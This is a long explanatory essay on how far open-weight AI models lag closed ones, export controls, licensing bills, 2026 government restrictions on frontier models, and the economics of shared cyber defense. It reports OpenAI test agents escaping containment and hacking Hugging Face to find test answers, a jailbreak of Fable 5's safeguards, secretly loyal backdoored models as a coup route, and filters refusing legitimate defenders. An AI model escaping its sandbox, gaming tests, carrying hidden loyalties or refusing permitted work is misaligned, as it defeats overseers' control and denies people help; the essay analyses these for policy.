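The Epoch AI figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and concerns GLM-5.3. The last row covers home hardware. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from six to 12 months earlier. It warns that the lag in real use could be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests.

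### Why the figures differ

How far one model lags behind others depends heavily on the skill tested. In Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3, reported by Axios, the model scored 84.5 percent at finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at developing exploits.

The lag between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days before Kimi's weights. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag shrinks whenever someone releases a strong open model, then grows by a day each day until the next one. A lag measured on release day therefore looks shorter than an average over several months.

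Evaluators also disagree about when one model has caught up with another. For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, allowing for statistical error. This gave a lag of four months. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI thinks both estimates may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and because leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

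A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI estimated that the same model was four to seven months behind. Both assessments can be right because closed models improved greatly in the spring of 2026.

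For fixed capabilities, the lag at release is the most useful of these figures because defenders can use it to estimate how long they have after a closed model first shows a dangerous skill. In hacking, that lag has recently been about four to seven months. AISI cautions against applying its result to other fields, so biology needs its own measurements.

### Can export controls lengthen the lag?

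Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. By the formula above, this sevenfold gap should put Chinese developers about 13 months behind, but the best Chinese model was three months behind.

America has far more chips than China, but this has not given it a long lead. This is partly because American companies divide their chips between serving many customers and training several rival models, so only some go into the country's best model. Chinese developers can also learn from American models. China's lag might be even shorter without export controls.

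Smuggling weakens the controls further. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and then sends them to China. They want more inspectors and cameras in data centers, and admit that location checks would reduce smuggling without ending it. Smuggling also becomes easier as training requires fewer chips. If training a model with some dangerous skill takes 6,000 chips this year, it will take about 1,000 next year at the sixfold rate. Toner therefore considers export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

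### Copying skills from closed models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer acquire part of a frontier model's ability without its weights and with less computing power, so export controls alone cannot prevent it.

Safeguards on the closed model may limit what a rival can copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out in summer 2026. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that in a test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 samples to produce the most serious type of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little of this skill.

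If that explanation is right, safeguards on closed models both stop individual misusers and slow the spread of the most dangerous skills. But any delay was short, because in August GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

Developers of open models can try something similar by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Users who remove a model's trained refusals still can't unlock a skill it never learned. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. The model's results on AISI's networks suggest that it still had considerable hacking skill, perhaps because hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. The method may work better for specialized knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus.

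### Rules based on computing power

Regulators have often used training compute to decide which models to oversee, because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

That line no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The line will also include more and more models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models above it will have been trained by 2030.

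A government could lower the threshold every year, but that would bring back Toner's uranium problem. It could instead test what models can do, which tracks a fixed capability much better. But the developer has usually finished training a model by the time a test reveals a dangerous capability, so the test can prevent the model's release but not its theft.

### Licensing bills in Congress

Three proposals before the US Congress rely largely on such tests. None was law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

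Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to full licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes the power to block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by about as much as they do now, they would probably have passed today's closed frontier by then.

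Hendrycks and colleagues want chip sales to require licenses but are wary of licensing AI developers. They argue that the best safeguards change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their models to cause serious harm, which resembles Buterin's liability proposal.

More importantly, an American license does not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Congress had banned every American open release, the lag on December 3 would have been the same. A license could still lengthen the lag indirectly. If American laboratories released their closed models later, rivals would have to wait longer to distill them, and tighter security would make the weights harder to steal.

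### China's draft export controls

Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a decision in Beijing could affect the lag more than any of these bills. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

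So the draft would mostly leave open the main route by which dangerous capabilities now spread. But it would still require a simplified form of licensing, and the commerce ministry names preventing misuse as one of its aims. If Chinese officials decided that a model endangered China itself, they could use the licensing process to stop its release. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for this kind of self-interested restraint, though the draft doesn't commit Beijing to it.

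### What a delay of a few months is worth

For some months in 2026, access to the most dangerous hacking skills depended on a few companies and one government. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare article, argued prematurely in June that open-weight models had made it pointless to restrict access to Anthropic's model. A month later Kimi K3 still could not write the most serious exploits, and no open model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks until the autumn.

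Those months have some value even if defenders do nothing with them, because attacks that need the new capability mostly can't happen yet. The delay also repeats with each new capability. If open models stay five months behind, ordinary criminals always work with tools five months old. For harms that society can absorb and repair, such as most fraud and ransomware, this could be a lasting benefit with modest drawbacks. The benefit is larger if defenders use the time to prepare, which is why Toner, who rejects indefinite nonproliferation, supports keeping new frontier models private for a while.

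A delay helps much less against catastrophes that a single failure can cause. Suppose a widely available capability carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year (an invented number). Holding it back for six months avoids about one percentage point of risk, but the chance of catastrophe over the ten years after its release is still about 18 percent unless something else lowers it.

The best argument for control, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that a government can restrict a few companies far more easily than it can organize defenses across society. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better methods have contributed more to recent progress. Most of that computing power is in the United States, so dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at a few laboratories there that officials can inspect and, if necessary,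 stop, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

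## What goes wrong when one authority holds control?

Having only a few frontier laboratories makes control easier, but it also makes it easier for spies to steal a dangerous model and for rulers to get one for themselves. Officials may also restrict models for bad reasons, and restrictions can take away tools that people need to defend themselves.

### Theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing employees and breaking into buildings. It also describes five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states from taking weights they badly wanted. RAND's researchers thought no laboratory could reach the highest level yet, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

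They advised laboratories to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems. This may seem strange, since a few stores of valuable weights make a tempting target. But each extra copy is one more thing to steal, and a thief needs only one. Suppose that five stores each face a 2 percent chance of theft a year (an invented number). The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is

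1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 percent.

Moving everything into a single store cuts this risk to 2 percent, if the store is guarded equally well and thieves try no harder. Even if every thief targeted that store, its risk would have to rise almost fivefold before the move made things worse.

Concentrating control probably makes theft less likely, but it can make a theft more harmful. If control has kept a capability scarce for years, the thief will have an advantage over almost everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan warned about this danger from a single leak.

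An accident in July 2026 gave some indication of how secure laboratories are now. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment and moved through the company's research network until they reached the internet. OpenAI did not mention any loss of weights, and its security team noticed the activity. But the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software along the way, and a skilled intruder might have done the same. OpenAI then tightened its controls, which slowed its research. Companies in a race have reason to put off measures that slow them down.

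Criminals have started to attack models too. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig found ransomware aimed at trained AI models on corporate networks. Owners may pay to recover a model because it was expensive to train and may have no backup. Such extortion doesn't show that criminals can steal frontier weights. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that states are the harder problem.

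### The restrictions of June and July 2026

Even if nobody steals a model, the authority in charge may use its power arbitrarily. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety order on his first day in office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that by May 2026, even committed deregulators in his administration had decided to make exceptions because of models that could hunt for software flaws.

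On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorizes mandatory licensing. The government kept its existing powers under other laws, and used one of them ten days later.

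On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) recounts that on June 12 the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

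The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same work, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also reports that government testers at CAISI found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

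Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official gave a different reason. The official said the model had to stay restricted until national security agencies had hardened their own systems, which might take a few weeks. This reason is more sensible, because it treats the restriction as time to prepare. But Anthropic could not have met this condition by fixing its safeguards, and its customers could not know which reason the government was acting on. Transformer accepts that government should oversee truly dangerous models, but objects that this decision was made only after release and without a formal test or agreed threshold.

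Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the default. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

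On June 26, the day OpenAI announced its limited release, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for what it called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The case ended in a bargain, and no court ruled on the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about ways around them, and computing power for joint research.

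In July, after more government testing, OpenAI announced a public launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

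The denial may be legally correct about OpenAI, which had been cooperating with officials since before the order to Anthropic. Even so, a company that has just watched a rival lose two products in one evening will find it hard to refuse a request. The government showed that it could stop a model within hours and reverse itself within three weeks, and that speed would be valuable in a real emergency. But the process had no step for telling a real emergency from a mistaken or hostile decision.

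### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By the time the Commerce Department worried that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, the Pentagon had already excluded the company for restricting its model too much. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. The company refused, and on March 3 he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using it in defense work.

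Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports the final decision in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation."

The appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other designation. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, and MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority's reasons included that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped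 it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

The California and Washington rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. A Chinese news report by 杨, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, explains that the law in the California case covers only adversaries who might sabotage or infiltrate government systems. The law in the Washington case defines a supply-chain risk more broadly and requires no bad motive. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

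The majority has a point, because an army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse a task during an operation, and it can buy from someone else. But the designation does more than end a purchase, because it also binds contractors. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are a form of decentralized control, and if the ruling stands, the government can make those limits expensive to keep.

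### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Those two uses, surveillance and armed force, are what a would-be dictator needs most. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that seizing power has always required many people's help. The robot armies Buterin describes would replace soldiers who might refuse orders. If AI could also replace officials who might resign or leak the plan, a very small group might be able to seize power even in an established democracy. The report describes three ways this could happen.

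- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person alone.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project trains a model to serve them while appearing normal. The model passes its security tests, an army installs it in its robots or command systems, and it later acts for its hidden master.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a laboratory or government keep the best AI for themselves. They use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power gradually until they can take over.

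Central control opens the last path most directly, because it is meant to limit who has the most capable models. If a government merged the leading laboratories into one project to make them easier to guard, it would also make secret loyalty more dangerous, since one hidden flaw could reach every agency that used the project's model. A leader who controlled that project could also shape the systems that replaced soldiers.

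None of this has happened, and the first two paths need AI that can run much of an army or a government. Access in June 2026 was also far from exclusive, since roughly 100 American organizations had Mythos 5 by the end of the month, though only with the government's approval. The danger would grow if the government approved fewer organizations while the models became much more capable.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers give their models rules against helping with coups, let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires publishing a model's weights. Publishing the weights would give a dictator's opponents some capability of their own, but the dictator might still have far more computing power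 to run the same model.

### When safeguards block the defenders

Restrictions can also hinder people responding to an attack. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack logs, which held more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the logs, or the credentials mentioned in them, to another company.

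Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own test agent, which had escaped onto the internet. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters switched off. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped them by the time OpenAI contacted it.

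Supporters of open models drew broad conclusions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues more narrowly that if the United States had banned Chinese open models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help.

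The incident shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender at the worst moment, and that a model some months behind the frontier was good enough for this job. It also shows that keeping weights private does not stop a dangerous model from causing harm if its owner loses control of it.

The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence about whether releasing such models makes the world safer overall. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and one case cannot show whether they or defenders gain more from it. Headlines also gave the Chinese model too much credit. Hugging Face writes that its own AI-assisted alerts first revealed the intrusion, and it credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis afterwards. The company's business depends on open models, but it still writes in its disclosure that the case is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

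The providers, not a central authority, blocked the logs, using filters they had designed. But government pressure can make such filters stricter, as it did when Anthropic accepted more false alarms to get Fable 5 back.

### How far checks would help

Verified access could solve much of the defenders' problem. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets approved security teams use its models for defense. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, its staff might have had the help they wanted. But if a prominent AI company had not arranged access in advance, many hospitals and water utilities won't have either. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Foreign defenders are worse off because, at the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government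 over access for its international partners. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, which depends on someone continuing to publish good open-weight models.

Published criteria would make arbitrary decisions harder. Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two, so an agreed standard might have prevented the June shutdown. However, companies that write the standard for their own products may make it too lenient. The government's own threshold rests on classified tests that outsiders cannot check.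 Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process, which the pending licensing bills might provide.

Courts can correct an abuse, but often too late. The California judge blocked the Pentagon's first designation about three weeks after Hegseth made it, which is longer than the 18 days the June restrictions lasted. The Washington court's decision in April is more worrying, because it deferred to the executive partly because of a war. A leader who wanted to abuse control over AI might well be able to cite a war or an emergency too.

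Another check is to require several people to agree, which protects well against misuse. If three officials must all approve a dangerous use of AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of approving it wrongly, the chance that all three do so is 0.1^3, or 0.1 percent. But letting any one of them shut a model down, as in Buterin's soft pause, makes needless shutdowns more common. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent.

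The calculation also assumes that the officials decide independently. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency consults several other officials before designating a model, but all of them serve the same president. Their agreement would be a weak check on a president who wanted the wrong outcome. Judges, legislators, rival companies or foreign governments would be better key holders, but they would decide more slowly.

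These checks could prevent much of the harm to defenders and many arbitrary restrictions. They do little to stop theft by a superpower, and they are weakest against a ruler who already commands the people meant to enforce them. Sharing the most capable models among several independent parties is the best protection against such a ruler, but if each party holds its own copy of the weights, thieves have more places to steal them from. If the parties only have access to a model on someone else's computers, whoever controls those computers can cut them off, as happened on June 12, when the government had Anthropic cut off its customers.

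## When does safety depend on the weakest, the strongest or the sum of defenders?

Decentralized defense avoids concentrating power in one government or laboratory, but it makes each person's safety depend partly on what others do. How much one person's carelessness endangers everyone else depends on how their separate efforts combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea rises above the lowest dike, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes the effort. Protection on Anarchia is a public good, meaning a benefit that people share whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people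 contribute, but Hirshleifer showed that there are other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n defenders, their shared protection F can take three forms:

- In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level, as on Anarchia: F = min(x₁, …, xₙ).
- In a best-shot good, the largest single contribution sets it, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters: F = max(x₁, …, xₙ).
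- In a summation good, the total sets it, as when many builders strengthen the same wall: F = x₁ + … + xₙ.

### Who pays and who free-rides

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these types to computer systems that depend on several people's work. Suppose that defender i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is

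P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where P(F) is the chance that the system holds. P rises with F, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Defenders acting for themselves stop when the next unit would cost them more than it brings them. For the group, it would be worth continuing until the next unit cost more than it brought everyone together.

In an invented example, a clinic, a school and a bank share a system. A working system is worth $40,000 to the clinic, $90,000 to the school and $360,000 to the bank. Each unit of effort costs $10,000, and with F units the system works with probability P(F) = F/(1 + F). If each had to protect the system alone, the clinic would buy 1 unit, the school 2 and the bank 5.

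| Type | What they do voluntarily | Chance the system holds | Best for the group | Chance then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Bank 5 units, others none | 83% | 6 units in total | 86% |
| Best shot | Bank 5 units, others none | 83% | 6 units from one defender | 86% |
| Weakest link | 1 unit each | 50% | About 3 units each | 75% |

In the summation case, the bank's 5 units are already more than the others would have bought, so the others contribute nothing. Varian shows that, in general, the defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. The bank stops slightly too early because it ignores what its effort is worth to the other two. The work may also fall to the wrong defender. If the school could do the same work a little more cheaply, the group would save money by having the school do it, but only the bank would have enough reason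 to.

Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the sum case, but under best shot a defender can't add to someone else's effort and has to exceed it alone. If two banks cared roughly equally, either might do the job, and each would have a reason to wait for the other. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

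In the weakest-link case, the clinic stops at 1 unit, and the others match it because anything more would be wasted. Any lower level that all three match, even zero, is also stable, but they would all prefer 1. Nobody free-rides in the usual sense, since a defender who cuts back also loses protection. But this case falls furthest below what the group could achieve, because the three defenders are so unequal. Varian finds that when all defenders have the same costs and benefits, their voluntary effort in the weakest-link case is the best for the group, however many there are.

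The bank has reason to help the clinic. Going from 1 unit to about 3 would cost the clinic roughly $20,000 and bring it only $10,000 in expected benefit, so it won't do this without help. The bank would gain about $91,000 if everyone went to 3 units, so it could pay for the clinic's extra effort as well as its own and still come out some $50,000 ahead. But it would need to know how little the clinic was doing, and to trust the clinic to spend the money on security.

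In Varian's model, adding defenders makes a summation good more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply, but it makes a weakest-link good less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds security very expensive. If the defenders are identical, adding more of them doesn't raise the voluntary supply of a summation good. A hundred clinics like the one above would still buy only 1 unit between them, which gives the system a 50 percent chance of holding. The best total would be 19 units, which gives a 95 percent chance. A software library with thousands of corporate users and a few volunteer maintainers is in much the same position.

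Who moves first also matters. Suppose that, with a summation good, the bank valued the system at only $250,000 and could credibly announce that it would do nothing. The school would then supply 2 units. The bank would gain about $167,000 without spending anything, compared with $160,000 after costs if it had supplied the 4 units it wanted, and the chance that the system holds would fall from 80 to 67 percent. Moving first does no such harm with a weakest-link good, because a defender who openly commits to a decent level can expect the others to match it, up to the level that the least motivated of them would accept.

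### What changes when someone attacks on purpose

Unlike the sea, which rises equally everywhere, an attacker can concentrate all its effort on one point. Varian describes a simple contest in which the attacker's effort subtracts from the defender's, and the result depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's is lower, it keeps attacking and the defender has to make as much effort as it can. AI that lowers the cost of attack could therefore suddenly turn a quiet situation into a constant struggle. But if AI cuts both sides' costs in the same proportion, the side with the advantage keeps it.

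An attacker gains a further advantage when there are several targets. Chowdhury et al. (2016) point out that any successful attack serves a terrorist group's purposes, so attackers face a best-shot problem, while the intelligence agencies opposing them face a weakest-link problem.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. Each side decides how much to spend, and each front works like a raffle, so a side that buys three-quarters of the tickets wins three times in four. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the solution. Let V be the value to the defender of holding all n fronts and A the value to the attacker of breaking through one. If V is at least (n − 1)A, their formulas imply that the defender holds everything with probability

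(V / (V + A))ⁿ.

A defender who cares five times as much as the attacker wins any one front 83 percent of the time, but wins all four fronts only 48 percent of the time. With seven fronts, its expected payoff is zero because the resources it uses to defend are worth as much, on average, as what it gains, and one time in six it surrenders without defending at all.

Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a simpler result, which they adapt from later work, some of it their own. Theirs is a survey of Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields. Both sides now have fixed budgets, and whoever commits more to a target is certain to win it. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender holds all n targets with probability

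1 − nY/(2X) when X is at least nY, and X/(2nY) when it is less.

Against an attacker with a budget of 1, a defender needs a budget of 100 to have a 95 percent chance of holding every target when there are 10, and a budget of 200 when there are 20. A defender with a budget of 10 has an even chance of holding all 10 targets.

The defender with 100 units picks a random amount between 0 and 20 and gives that same amount to every target, so no target is weaker than the others. The attacker does nothing nine times out of ten. Otherwise it attacks a single target with a random amount, also between 0 and 20. It wins half of these attacks, so the defender loses one time in twenty.

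The attacker can do this only because the model limits each side's average spending, which lets the attacker save up for a large attack. If the attacker could never spend more than 1 unit at a time, a defender with 10 units could put 1 on each target and never lose, since the model awards ties to the defender. The figure of 100 therefore depends on the model's assumptions, but in both versions twice as many targets need twice the budget.

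The model also has a single defender who can spread the budget evenly, which decentralized defenders usually can't do. Suppose ten independent owners have 100 units between them, but nine have 11 each and the tenth has 1. An attacker who knows this can take the tenth target almost every time by spending barely more than 1 unit. If that breach brings down the other nine, their 99 units haven't protected them.

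Kovenock and colleagues tested both theories on 96 students, who attacked and defended four targets with tokens. In the raffle version, attackers should in theory spread their tokens over all four targets, because the first tokens spent on a target raise the chance of winning it the most. But more than half the time they attacked only one target or none, and they attacked all four less than a quarter of the time. The result suggests that defenders should prepare for concentrated attacks even where theory predicts dispersed ones, though students playing for tokens may behave differently from criminals or spies.

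### Sorting AI-enabled threats by type

Most defenses against AI misuse resemble one of the three types, at least roughly.

| Task | What decides the outcome | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a shared software library | The least careful contributor | Weakest link |
| Finding flaws in common code | The work of all testers together | Summation |
| Designing a vaccine | The best design | Best shot |
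| Containing an outbreak | The place that contains it worst | Weakest link |
| Protecting a company network | The easiest way in | Weakest link, if one breach opens everything |
| Keeping a dangerous model scarce | The developer most willing to release one | Weakest link |

In *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, Azouvi and Hicks (2022) note that one piece of software can depend on its weakest contributor, its strongest contributor and the combined effort of all of them. Its correctness can depend on the developer who introduces bugs, its overall design on one good architect, and its testing on everyone who looks for bugs.

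AI may make finding flaws more of a best-shot problem, in which the result depends on the strongest defender. Testers' efforts add up only if they find different flaws. If one model can find nearly everything the others would, a single company's scan can serve everyone who uses the code. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects came fairly close to this. However, someone still has to write each fix, and then every organization has to install it. Installation is a weakest-link problem wherever one unpatched machine exposes the rest. A great improvement in finding flaws can therefore do little for safety at first. For example, volunteer maintainers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports.

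One laboratory can design a vaccine for the whole world, factories everywhere can add to the supply of doses, and containing the disease may depend on the country that vaccinates the fewest people.

Central control, in the last row of the table, also depends on its weakest link, the least careful developer. Ten careful laboratories cannot keep a capability scarce if an eleventh publishes the weights of a comparable model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. But central control needs restraint from perhaps a dozen developers, whereas weakest-link defenses may need competent work from thousands of hospitals and utilities. That advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper and more developers must show restraint.

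### How compartments change the type

All the weakest-link results assume that losing one target means losing everything. Brooks points out that this isn't true even on Anarchia, because an inhabitant can build a dike around all of his own land, including the border with his neighbor. If two people split a square island down the middle, one of them can become independent by building along three sides instead of two. The inner dike also protects the neighbor, who still builds only two. If the dikes are equally high, the owners build five sides in total, a quarter more than the four needed to protect the whole island together. Brooks shows that separate dikes can still be better if one owner cares very little about flooding, but that cooperation can be better when both care enough.

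A company can do the same with its network by putting barriers between departments, so that an intruder in one can't reach the others. Paarporn and Marden's survey shows how much this could save. When each target has its own separate value, a defender with at least as large a budget as the attacker expects to keep a share

1 − Y/(2X)

of the total value, however many targets there are. Against an attacker with a budget of 1, the defender can expect to keep 95 percent with a budget of 10, compared with the 100 it needed when one breach out of ten lost everything. Adding more targets of the same total value no longer makes defense more expensive.

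The two 95 percent figures describe different risks. Without compartments, the company has a one in twenty chance of losing everything, while with them it loses a twentieth of its value on average, which most companies would survive.

Compartments can also fail together. If every department runs the same flawed program or accepts the same administrator's password, an intruder who gets through one barrier can probably get through the others. Hospitals with separate networks may share a supplier whose software connects to each of them.

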